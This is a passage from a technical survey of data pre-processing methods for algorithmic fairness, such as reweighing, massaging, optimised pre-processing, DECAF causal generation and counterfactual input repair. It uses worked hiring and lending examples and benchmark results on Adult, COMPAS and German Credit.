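Reweighing does not change the best classifier, which picks everyone with an unbroken record. It selects 60% of the men and 25% of the women, with true positive rates of 83% and 50% respectively. Sharma and colleagues use reweighing only as a first step towards an ideal distribution.

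### Relabelling and resampling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders also propose *massaging*, which changes labels. A model first scores each person's chance of a positive label. The program then relabels the highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the same number of the lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. The number of pairs is

M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number)

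In the example, this is 0.3 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 7.2, which Kamiran and Calders would round up to 8. The employer's file would then list 28 of 60 men (47%) and 20 of 40 women (50%) as hired.

The formula also shows how much accuracy a classifier would lose by reaching parity if the original labels were right. A perfect classifier would have to misclassify 7.2 men and 7.2 women per 100 applicants to reach parity at the same overall hiring rate, so its accuracy would fall from 100% to 85.6%.

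Resampling is for training algorithms that can't use weights. It builds a new table with the weighted counts, here about 29 hired men, 31 rejected men, 19 hired women and 21 rejected women. *Uniform sampling* chooses the records at random. *Preferential sampling* drops the lowest-scoring hired men and the highest-scoring rejected women, and duplicates the lowest-scoring hired women and the highest-scoring rejected men.

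Massaging and preferential sampling target borderline people, so, unlike reweighing, they change the typical features of groups such as hired women and rejected men. This may be why they gave better combinations of accuracy and parity on the Adult dataset. A decision tree trained on the original data had a parity gap of 16.5 points between men and women. Dropping the sex column did not reduce the gap (16.7 points), because other columns indicate sex. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. This loss is larger than it seems, because always predicting a low income would be right about 76% of the time. Kamiran and Calders also found that massaging worked better with classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees.

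### Choosing the edit by optimisation

Massaging changes only labels, and nothing in the method limits how drastic a change is for the person concerned. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, let a program choose how to edit both features and labels. The edit is random: for each kind of person, the program sets the probability of every possible new record. If *d* is the group, (*x*, *y*) the original features and label, and (*x̂*, *ŷ*) the edited ones, it chooses P(x̂, ŷ | x, y, d) to

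- minimise the distance between the distributions of (x̂, ŷ) and (x, y), measured for example by KL divergence
- keep |P(ŷ | d₁) / P(ŷ | d₂) − 1| at or below a limit ε, for each label and every pair of groups
- keep the average distortion at or below a limit *c*, for every combination of d, x and y

The user decides how much distortion each change counts as. For instance, changing a very low credit score to a very high one might count as a huge distortion. Without the third condition, the program could replace everyone's record with a random one from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and the groups would have equal outcomes, but the records would no longer describe the people they belong to.

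The second and third conditions can conflict, leaving the program with no solution. Suppose the distortion limit allows the program to change the label of at most 10% of any kind of applicant in the hiring example. It can then lower the men's hiring rate from 60% to 54% at most, and raise the women's from 30% to 37%. Since 54 is 46% more than 37, there is no solution if ε is below 0.46. Editing features wouldn't help, because the fairness condition concerns only labels. Exact parity would require a limit of about 23%.

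Calmon and colleagues encountered this problem with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. With *c* at 0.25, they found no solution at an ε of about 0.2. With a looser distortion limit of 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the program changed the recorded reoffending rates as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
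| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest rate is now 10% above the lowest, the maximum ε permits. None of the rates rose, because Calmon and colleagues put a very high penalty on recording someone who hadn't reoffended as a reoffender. The program mostly relabelled young Black men as not having reoffended, or moved them from the under-25 age group to the 25–45 group.

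Reweighing does not change the records of new applicants, but the method of Calmon and colleagues also produces a rule for editing their features, by averaging over the labels they might have. Two people with identical records can receive different edits, and applying the rule requires each person's group. The fairness guarantee holds approximately for new people if the sample is large compared with the number of possible records, so Calmon and colleagues used only a few broad categories for age and past offences.

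The conference version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, adds results for trained models. On COMPAS, optimised pre-processing brought the ratio between the groups' positive rates close to the chosen limit, but it reduced accuracy more than learned fair representations (LFR), an earlier method that re-encodes each record. On Adult, LFR at its recommended settings reduced the disparity only slightly, while optimised pre-processing reduced it further but again lost some accuracy.

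### Recent benchmarks

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) present FairPrep, a program for comparing methods that edit data before training. They applied four methods to three datasets, including German Credit, which classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. Each cell in the results table gives the gap in percentage points between the groups' shares of positive labels after editing, followed by the overall share of positive labels.

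| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5; 23.9% | 13.5; 53.0% | 7.5; 70.0% |
| Reweighing | 0; 23.9% | 0; 53.0% | 0; 70.0% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 5.0; 25.2% | 5.4; 52.9% | 5.2; 69.4% |
| LFR | 4.3; 9.5% | 0.8; 3.1% | 0; 100% |
| Disparate impact remover | 19.5; 23.9% | 13.5; 53.0% | 7.5; 70.0% |

These figures describe the data, not a trained model, and some of them follow directly from how the methods work. Reweighing always brings the gap to zero. The disparate impact remover edits features but not labels, so a measure based on labels can't show whether it helps. The LFR results are more informative, because LFR reached parity in German Credit by labelling every applicant a good risk, which makes the data useless for training. Oldfield and colleagues report trained-model results only for reweighing with logistic regression on Adult. There, the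 parity gap moved closer to zero over a wide range of thresholds, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with positive and negative labels, stayed about the same.

The benefits were smaller in other benchmarks. *Where to Intervene?* compared eight methods on four datasets, mainly using artificial records with noise added to protect privacy. Reweighing was the most stable of the three methods that edit the data. It reduced the parity gap more than the TPR gap, as expected of a method that equalises labels but does not change features. It also reduced accuracy somewhat. Adjusting a model's outputs after training generally gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighing a fixed dataset came second on fairness in 9 of 16 cases, but the improvement was modest and the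 classifier performed worse in every scenario.

Engineers can also combine corrections. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested optimised pre-processing and eight other methods, alone and in 50 combinations. The combinations were generally fairer but less accurate, and some made predictions worse for the privileged group.

### Should base rates be equal?

All these methods are meant to remove differences in recorded outcomes between groups. Critics object that the groups' true rates may differ, in which case the edit imposes an equality that the data don't support.

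Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm reweighing can do, using 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 records in which every label was correct. In one setting, a medical condition affected 13.5% of a minority, which made up 20% of the population, and 10% of everyone else. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' true positive rates under a logistic regression from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of this reduction came from detecting fewer cases in the minority. The minority's true positive rate fell from 69.3% to 63.2%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy and the gap would not detect the harm.

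The harm was greatest for small groups. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its true positive rate fell by only 2 points. Reweighing moves each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the majority's rate, so the minority's predictions move further. Ionescu and colleagues tried six types of classifier, and with every one the minority lost more than a majority would have.

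The usual reply is that the recorded labels may be biased, like the assessors' ratings in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. Ionescu and colleagues accept that this can also happen in medicine. Women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so records may undercount their cases. Reweighing would then raise their predicted risk, which may correct for the undercount.

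But biased labels don't imply that the true rates are equal. If the employer in the hiring example wrongly rejected four suitable women, the women's true rate is 40%, and reweighing sets it too high, at 48%. If it wrongly rejected 12, the true rate is 60%, and 48% is too low. In both cases reweighing lowers the men's rate from 60% to 48%, even if all their labels were correct. The hiring table is the same either way, so only outside evidence, such as an audit of past decisions or data on later performance, can show which correction is right.

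Sometimes the law requires equality even when the true rates differ between groups. Male drivers have more accidents, yet the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not charge women less. Kamiran and Calders accept that insurers may still use a driver's own accident record, even if they refuse more men than women as a result. They suggest that future methods should remove only the differences that attributes like this one don't explain, which requires the same kind of judgement as choosing admissible attributes in Capuchin.

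Calmon and colleagues' method can also use a target rate for positive labels instead of comparing the groups with each other. For the Adult dataset, they used the existing overall rate as the target, but acknowledged that this could perpetuate bias in the original data. They say that how to choose a fairer target is largely an open question.

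## Collecting different data or generating it from an edited model of its causes

Reweighing and relabelling adjust records that an organisation already has. The organisation can change the distribution more directly by collecting different records or measuring something new about each person. Both can be expensive, so it helps to know first why a model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

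### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error for each group into three parts. They consider the models they would get by training one on each of many datasets of the same size drawn from the same distribution.

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome.
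- *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best possible one. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has this fault however much data there is.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because each model learned from a different sample, so its predictions scatter around the typical one.

With squared error, the three parts add up, and so do the differences between the groups:

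gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A similar formula holds for yes-or-no predictions, but its noise and variance terms have weights that can be negative, because random variation sometimes corrects a prediction that is usually wrong.

Suppose an employer predicts applicants' later performance scores, with these errors:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 6 | 2 | Better features |
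| Bias | 1 | 1 | 0 | A different type of model |
| Variance | 1 | 4 | 3 | More records |
| Mean squared error | 6 | 11 | 5 | |

Enough extra records of women would lower their variance to the men's level and reduce the gap to 2. The remaining gap exists because the features predict women's performance less well, and a better test might remove it. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups and no new information is available, a model can close the gap only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictor. A fairness constraint on the model might therefore close the gap by making predictions about men worse.

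Noise is hard to measure directly. Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, while δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many records.

### When more records help

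Chen and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict income on the Adult dataset without the sex column. The models missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of 6 points in true positive rate. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records had reduced this gap by 40% and also lowered error rates.

However, the fitted curves implied that unlimited data from the same distribution would still leave a TPR gap of about 4 points and a false positive gap of about 8 points, with the false positive gap roughly unchanged from its present size. The TPR gap was widest among executives and managers, where the models missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which would add a new feature.

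In predicting book ratings, the remedy was to collect more data. Chen and colleagues used 13,244 reviews from the website Goodreads, only 18% of which were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, but the two curves had almost the same δ, so noise could not explain the gap. They then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

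Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those whose ethnicity was "other". The curves suggested that more notes of the same kind would not help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results or more detailed histories. They did not collect these data, so the recommendation is untested. Their simulations also show that δ is hard to estimate from samples of realistic size.

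### Dividing a collection budget

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, present a program that decides how many new records to collect for each group, or *slice*. It works in four steps:

1. Train models on samples of different sizes and measure the loss on each slice. (Loss is a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence.)
2. Fit a curve of the form *bn*^(−*a*) to each slice's loss.
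3. Choose the number of new records *dᵢ* for each slice.
4. Collect some of them, refit the curves, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 3 minimises

Σ bᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + λ Σ max(0, bᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ)/A − 1)

subject to Σ cᵢdᵢ = B, where *nᵢ* is a slice's current size, *cᵢ* the cost of one record, *B* the budget and *A* the average loss. The second sum penalises slices whose loss is above average, and the user chooses its weight, λ.

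Suppose an employer has 100 records of women and 100 of men, and can afford 300 more. The women's curve is 8*n*^(−0.5) and the men's is a much flatter 0.6*n*^(−0.1).

| | Women's loss | Men's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 150 more of each | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 300 more women | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Collecting new examples only of women gives both the lowest average loss and the smallest gap. In practice, adding data to one slice can also change the loss on others, so the program refits the curves. For example, in a dataset of faces, adding pictures of white men reduced the loss for white women but increased it for most other groups.

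The table compares Slice Tuner with collecting the same number of examples for every slice. Each cell gives the loss, followed by the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss.

| Dataset | New records | Before | Equal numbers | Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (ten types of clothing) | 3,000 | 0.472; 0.283 | 0.355; 0.230 | 0.341; 0.173 |
| UTKFace (faces, eight groups by race and sex) | 3,000 | 0.562; 0.091 | 0.554; 0.081 | 0.547; 0.071 |
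| Adult (four groups by race and sex) | 300 | 0.263; 0.103 | 0.257; 0.099 | 0.253; 0.094 |

Slice Tuner did better each time, but its gains were much smaller for groups of people than for types of clothing. Equal loss is also a different aim from equal opportunity. Models on Adult are usually more accurate for women than for men, so a program that equalises loss could spend most of its budget on data about men, even though the models miss a larger share of high earners among women than among men.

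Tae and Whang simulated collection for Adult and the clothing pictures by holding back some of the data they already had. For the faces, they paid crowd workers 4 cents for each picture found on the web. Finding a picture took 68 seconds on average for a Black man and 105 seconds for an Indian woman, so the program treated a picture of an Indian woman as 1.5 times as expensive. They also had to remove duplicates and pictures of people from the wrong group. A medical record or a year of job performance data would cost far more to collect.

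Deck and colleagues found six studies that extend existing data, including these two. They point out that finding out whether more data would improve fairness requires either acquiring more or withholding some of the existing data, whereas most case studies use all the data available.

### Why more data can repeat the same bias

Both studies measure error against the recorded labels, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in those labels. In the earlier example, the employer's assessors recorded 30 of 100 women as suitable when 50 were. The 95% confidence interval for the recorded rate is 21% to 39%. If the same assessors rated 10,000 women, the interval would narrow to between 29.1% and 30.9%, and the employer would be more certain of a figure that is 20 percentage points too low.

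Splitting the error into noise, bias and variance would not reveal the problem. A model that reproduced the assessors' ratings perfectly would have none of the three for either sex, but it would still reject 20 suitable women out of every 100.

Collecting more data in its original proportions can narrow gaps in error, as on Adult, where the gap fell by 40% when the sample grew this way. Tae and Whang say that such collection does not fix bias at all, which is too strong for gaps in error but right for biased labels. To correct those labels, the employer needs new ones from a different process, such as a new assessment or later job performance. If it can't get them, it can instead model how the data arose and edit the model.

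### Cutting edges in a causal model

In *DECAF* (2021), van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues present a program that does this. Unlike Capuchin, which repairs an existing table, DECAF generates every row from scratch. The user supplies a causal graph, in which an arrow, or *edge*, runs from each cause to its effect. The graph defines a *structural causal model*, with one equation for each column:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ, Zᵢ)

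*Zᵢ* is random and stands for everything the graph leaves out. DECAF learns each function *fᵢ* with a small neural network. Together these networks form the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network learns to distinguish artificial records from real ones, and the generator learns to produce records that the second network classifies as real. After training, DECAF fills in each new record one column at a time, causes before effects.

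Consider a hiring graph with these paths:

- sex → hired
- sex → career break → hired
- sex → degree subject → hired
- test score → hired

The user chooses one of three fairness definitions. *Fairness through unawareness* forbids only the direct use of sex. *Conditional fairness* also forbids indirect influence, except through attributes the user considers admissible, here the degree subject. *Demographic parity* forbids all influence, direct or indirect. The table shows which edges into "hired" DECAF cuts.

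| Edge into "hired" from | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Career break | Keep | Cut | Cut |
| Degree subject | Keep | Keep | Cut |
| Test score | Keep | Keep | Keep |

DECAF removes the influence of career breaks on hiring and leaves their relationship with sex intact. If it instead cut the edge from sex to career break, women in the artificial data would take no more career breaks than men. But a model trained on that data would still learn to reject people with career breaks, and real women take more of them.

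To cut the edge from sex to "hired", DECAF gives the network that generates "hired" a substitute value for the applicant's sex. Suppose 60% of applicants are men and, other things being equal, the assessors hire 60% of men and 30% of women. For each applicant, DECAF draws the substitute at random, with a 60% chance of "man" and a 40% chance of "woman". Both sexes then have a hiring rate of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. The record still shows the person's own sex.

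A random substitute spreads the disadvantage instead of removing it, since some men are now rejected because DECAF drew "woman" for them. The user can instead set the substitute to "man" for everyone, which gives both sexes a rate of 60%. This is better if the assessors were unfair to women and right about men, but the user can't establish that from the data.

DECAF does not support equal opportunity, which depends on how the errors of a model later trained on the data are distributed among people with a given true label. Removing edges from the causal graph determines which attributes influence the label, but not how accurate that model will be.

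### Results on income and credit

Van Breugel and colleagues generated artificial versions of the Adult dataset, trained a neural network on each, and tested it on real records. AUROC measures how well the network ranks high earners above low earners, with guessing giving 0.5. The "direct effect" is the change in predictions when only the recorded sex changes. For conditional fairness, they treated occupation, working hours, type of employer and education as admissible.

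| Training data | AUROC | Parity gap (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.807 | 18.0 | 11.6 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FairGAN, an earlier fair generator | 0.766 | 9.7 | 0.9 |

The small parity gap after the unawareness cut is surprising, because that cut leaves every indirect path in place. In the appendix to *DECAF*, dropping the sex column before training the generator had much the same effect, leaving a gap of 4.4 points. Yet when Kamiran and Calders dropped the column from the real data, the gap did not fall at all. Perhaps the generator loses some of the links between sex and the other columns.

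An experiment on credit approval is more persuasive because the researchers knew the unbiased labels. They denied credit at random to people from one ethnic group, generated data from the biased records, and tested the resulting models on the group's original labels. AUROC was 0.713 without cuts and 0.877 after the unawareness cut. Removing the bias made the model more accurate, as one would expect when the bias is in the training labels but not the test labels.

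### When the graph is wrong

Users rarely know the true graph, but van Breugel and colleagues show that DECAF doesn't need all of it to satisfy unawareness or demographic parity. For these definitions, the graph must be correct about certain independences between columns, but not about the direction of every edge. They used a graph from earlier research for Adult and one found by an algorithm for the credit data.

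The researchers also altered the credit graph at random. Deleting edges made the artificial data less realistic, while adding or reversing them did little harm. The unawareness cut still removed the direct bias. In another test, they hid the education column, and DECAF still reduced bias about as much as FairGAN did.

These tests barely cover the most damaging mistake for demographic parity, which is to miss an indirect path. Only one of the credit graph's 40 edges was indirectly biased, and the researchers did not let random additions create another. If the hiring graph omitted the edge from sex to career break, DECAF would treat career breaks like test scores and keep their influence on hiring. A model trained on the artificial data would then learn to reject people with career breaks, while the user believed the bias was gone.

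### Recent work on fair synthetic data

Generated records can also change a group's share of the dataset. The hospital data in *FairTabGen* (2025) were 82% White and 18% Black. In the generated data, White representation was about 30% lower and Black representation about 31% higher, while the sex ratio hardly changed. A larger share gives a group more weight in training, but the new records can contain only what the generator learned from the real ones.

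Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether DECAF's cuts work in other generators. They did 2,520 runs with nine generators on Adult and COMPAS. Three were "marginals-based": they count how often values occur together in selected pairs of columns, then generate records that match those counts. To cut a link, they skip the pairs that would create it. The other six followed a causal graph, using either GANs or diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records.

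The table gives the average results on Adult. Each cell shows the parity gap in points among real people, followed by AUROC.

| Generator | No cut | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 21.0; 0.79 | 19.2; 0.80 | 12.5; 0.74 | 10.3; 0.64 |
| Causal GAN | 16.4; 0.77 | 14.4; 0.76 | 3.6; 0.61 | 1.8; 0.54 |
| Causal diffusion | 15.9; 0.81 | 15.9; 0.81 | 3.9; 0.62 | 2.5; 0.49 |

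The method transfers, but the unawareness cut had far less effect than in the 2021 experiment. Golob and colleagues report the worst gap across attributes that can include race and native country, which may account for part of the difference. They call causal diffusion the fairest of the three families. With the demographic parity cut, however, its AUROC on Adult was no better than guessing, and a model that can't predict income can easily give similar predictions across groups. Almost every useful column in Adult is related to sex or race, so the cut removes nearly everything that predicts income.

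Per edge cut, AUROC fell about 2.5 times as much with a causal graph as with a marginals-based generator. The program cuts an edge after the causal generator has learned its functions, so the substitute values can create combinations that were not in the training data. A marginals-based generator leaves out the pair from the start.

Many organisations publish artificial records to protect privacy. Six of the nine generators offer *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the released data reveal little about any one person. More noise did not make the cuts less effective. After the conditional fairness cut, the average gap was between 9 and 13 points at all three privacy levels. However, one private GAN failed in 47% of its runs by giving everyone the same outcome.

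A publisher could also leave the generator unchanged and let users correct the bias later. The July 2026 benchmark *Where to Intervene?* tested such corrections on differentially private data. Across 20,998 matched comparisons, they reduced the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points on average and the parity gap by 8.8, but widened the difference in accuracy between groups by 2 points. Adjusting a model's outputs worked best overall. On a combined score for fairness and performance, it beat correcting the data in 73% of comparisons and constraining training in 79%. According to the benchmark, this is because output adjustments don't have to learn from the noisy records.

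Golob and colleagues then tested their own cuts on the same benchmark, using one marginals-based generator. The table gives some of the parity gaps, in points, under fairly weak privacy. "Equalised odds" means equal true and false positive rates across groups.

| Correction | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 19.0 |
| Reweighing | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Outputs adjusted for equalised odds | 1.5 | 2.3 |
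| Generator cut for conditional fairness | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| Generator cut for demographic parity | 0.6 | 14.8 |

Removing edges worked best on Adult, but adjusting outputs worked much better on COMPAS. However, no method was more than about a percentage point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, so the models in the table have little practical use.

Golob and colleagues also argue that editing the generator keeps the correction in the published table, whereas a user can skip any correction that comes later. This matters when the publisher has no contact with the people who use its data. Editing the generator does not guarantee that their models will be fair, and *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the same warning about fair training data in general. DECAF's proof applies to the best possible predictor of one chosen outcome, so a user who trains a weaker model or predicts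 a different column still has to test the result on real people.

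## Changing one group's inputs in front of a model that stays fixed

Removing edges in a generator helps only if somebody then trains a new model on the artificial records. Many organisations can't do that, because they buy a finished model that the vendor controls. Colleges, for example, buy early warning systems that predict which students will drop out. A college can usually change only the data it feeds into such a system and the scores that come out (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Theatre*). Users of closed language models such as GPT-4o have the same problem. They see the model's answers, and at best the probabilities behind them, but not its weights or internal representations (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*).

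*Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) proposes a program that edits the records of the group the model serves worse, the *target group*, and passes them to the unchanged model. It leaves the records of the other group, the *baseline group*, as they are.

The organisation needs to measure the model's errors before it decides which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues tried six corrections on 168,550 student records, and two of their implementations favoured groups that were already better off, because those two used group size as the measure of disadvantage.

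### The counterfactual distribution

The user first chooses a disparity, such as the gap between the groups' false positive rates. The program then looks for a *counterfactual distribution*, which is a distribution Q of the target group's inputs that minimises |M(Q)|, where M(Q) is the disparity when that group's inputs follow Q. It does not change the model, the baseline group, or the relationship between inputs and true labels within the target group.

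Giving the target group the baseline group's input distribution can widen the disparity between them. In a two-feature example from Wang, Ustun and Calmon, this raises the false positive gap from 25.1% to 43.6%, while the counterfactual distribution reduces it to zero.

The gap can rise because the same features are associated with different outcomes in the two groups. If the outcomes were the same, a model that ignored group membership would make the same errors on the same inputs, and matching one group's inputs to the other's would close the gap.

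Suppose a lender buys a model that predicts default for everyone who changed jobs in the past year. A false positive is someone who would repay but whom the model predicts will default. The lender has 120 applicants of each sex.

| | Changed jobs | Of these, would repay | Did not change jobs | Of these, would repay | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
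| Women | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Women, with men's inputs | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Women, counterfactual | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A recent job change is a strong sign of default among men but a much weaker one among women. Men also change jobs more often, so giving women the men's job histories would give more women a feature that raises their predicted risk too much. The counterfactual distribution has fewer job changers than either real group.

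The right counterfactual distribution depends on which disparity it is meant to remove. The model originally predicts default for 67% of the men and 50% of the women. Under the counterfactual distribution, it predicts default for 33% of the women, so closing the false positive gap doubles the gap in predicted default rates from 17 to 33 points. A lender who wanted demographic parity could have used the men's input distribution for the women, because demographic parity doesn't depend on who would repay.

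### Distributional descent

To find a counterfactual distribution, the program needs to know which records contribute most to the disparity. The *influence function* measures how fast the disparity changes when copies of a record *x* replace a tiny share ε of the target group's records:

ψ(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [M((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − M(P)] / ε

Here P is the group's current distribution, and δₓ is a distribution that contains only the record *x*. For a gap in false positive rates, this works out as

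ψ(x) = r(x) × (h(x) − FPR) / R

In the loan example, h(x) is 1 if the model predicts default and 0 if it doesn't, and r(x) is the probability that a woman with record *x* would repay. R is the share of women who would repay, and FPR is the women's false positive rate. A job changer has an influence of 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) / 0.75, or 0.44, and any other woman has an influence of −0.44. If job changers replaced 1% of the women's records, the false positive rate would rise by about 0.44 percentage points.

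The lender can find h(x) by querying the model, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal how the model works. But the lender has to get r(x) from a second model, fitted to women's past outcomes. McConvey and colleagues chose to adjust outputs partly because changing a closed model's inputs can have unpredictable effects. Querying the model on real records removes some of that uncertainty, at least until the vendor updates the model.

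*Distributional descent* then moves the group's distribution in small steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every record in the target group's sample.
2. Give each record a weight of 1 − εψ(x), where ε is now the size of the step, so that records that widen the gap count for less.
3. Draw a new sample using these weights.
4. Measure the disparity again, and repeat until it stops shrinking.

With a step of 0.375, the lender's sample of women changes from 60 job changers and 60 others to 50 and 70, and the false positive rate falls from 33% to 26%. The influences change to 0.47 and −0.33 because they depend on the current distribution. A second step of 0.43 gives 40 job changers and 80 others, which closes the gap.

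Unlike the weights in reweighing, those in distributional descent depend on people's features and on how one particular model responds to them. The resampled records serve only as a target for the program that changes the group's inputs, and nobody trains a new model on them.

### From a distribution to edited records

The resampled women are hypothetical, whereas a real applicant arrives with her own record. The program therefore needs a rule for editing records, and Wang, Ustun and Calmon derive one by optimal transport. Let T(x, x′) be the share of the group that moves from record *x* to record *x′*, and c(x, x′) the cost of that change. The program minimises

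Σ c(x, x′) T(x, x′)

on condition that the shares leaving each *x* add up to P(x) and the shares arriving at each *x′* add up to Q(x′). This is a linear program, which the accompanying code package, *ctfdist*, passes to a commercial solver. A new applicant with record *x* then receives record *x′* with probability T(x, x′) / P(x). Some transport repairs move all groups to a midpoint, but this one moves only the target group.

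In the loan example, the number of job changers has to fall from 60 to 40, so the program gives each of them a one-in-three chance of having the job change removed from her record. It has to pick at random, because these women's records are identical. A fixed rule would edit all of them or none, and the women's false positive rate would be zero or 33%.

Editing records does not fully reproduce the effect predicted from the counterfactual distribution. The program edits the records of 20 women, ten of whom would repay. That leaves 20 wrong predictions among the 90 women who would repay, a false positive rate of 22% rather than the predicted 20%. In the counterfactual distribution, every woman without a recent job change would repay, but half of the edited women will still default because editing a woman's record doesn't improve her finances. When Wang, Ustun and Calmon applied their map to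 synthetic data, the false positive gap also fell short of zero, dropping from 29.1% to 4.1%. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on true labels.

A transport table also becomes impractical when there are too many possible inputs to list, as with photographs. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead train a neural network to alter each picture before it reaches the deployed model. A second network is trained to detect attributes such as gender in the model's internal representations, and the first learns alterations that prevent this detection. The alterations also worked on commercial systems whose parameters the researchers could not see.

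### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Wang, Ustun and Calmon tested their preprocessor on Adult, with women as the target group, and on the COMPAS criminal records. A negative gap means the disparity has reversed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: demographic parity gap | 0.178 | −0.007 |
| Adult: AUROC for women | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| COMPAS: gap in false negative rates | 0.137 | 0.088 |

The repair nearly eliminated the parity gap on Adult, but it made the model less accurate at ranking women by income. The model originally ranked a low-earning woman above a high-earning one about 10% of the time. With the edited records, the same model did so about 24% of the time, because some of the records no longer described the women accurately.

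A buyer who receives scores from the vendor, rather than only yes-or-no answers, has a simpler way to reach parity. Lowering the threshold for women raises their positive rate without changing the order in which the model ranks them, so their AUROC stays the same. ThresholdOptimizer, a program in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, sets a separate threshold for each group. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested it in eight evaluations, including lending and healthcare. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the parity gap began above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap began below 5 points. These results give a buyer reason to check that a gap is large before trying to repair it.

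On COMPAS, the repair removed only about a third of the gap. This may be partly because the edited records don't match the true outcomes, a problem that affects every disparity based on error rates.

It's also doubtful that the target group, white defendants, benefited. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2018), an earlier paper that uses the same data, defines a positive label as re-arrest within two years of release. If the later experiment uses the same labels, a false negative is a defendant who was re-arrested although the model predicted otherwise. Reducing white defendants' false negative rate then means predicting re-arrest for more of them, which makes the errors more equal but doesn't help the defendants who receive those predictions.

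### Reading the changed features

Wang, Ustun and Calmon also publish a table that compares how common each feature is in the target group before and after the change. For demographic parity on the Adult dataset, the share of women who are married would rise from 18% to 39%. Such figures are easier to understand than the coordinates of an edited embedding.

The 39% indicates that the model treats marriage as a sign of high income. It gives no reason to think that a woman's own pay would rise if she married, because a married person's recorded income in Adult can be the household's. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) found that 11% of women and 30% of men in the raw data had a high income, and that marital status accounted for most of the difference, followed by education. Adjusting for related attributes changed the figures to 23% and 25%. The paper concludes that nobody should use Adult to investigate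 gender discrimination.

Many input distributions can give the same positive rate, so 39% is only one possible answer. Another distribution might leave marriage as it is and change education or working hours. Distributional descent finds a distribution that it can reach from the group's existing records.

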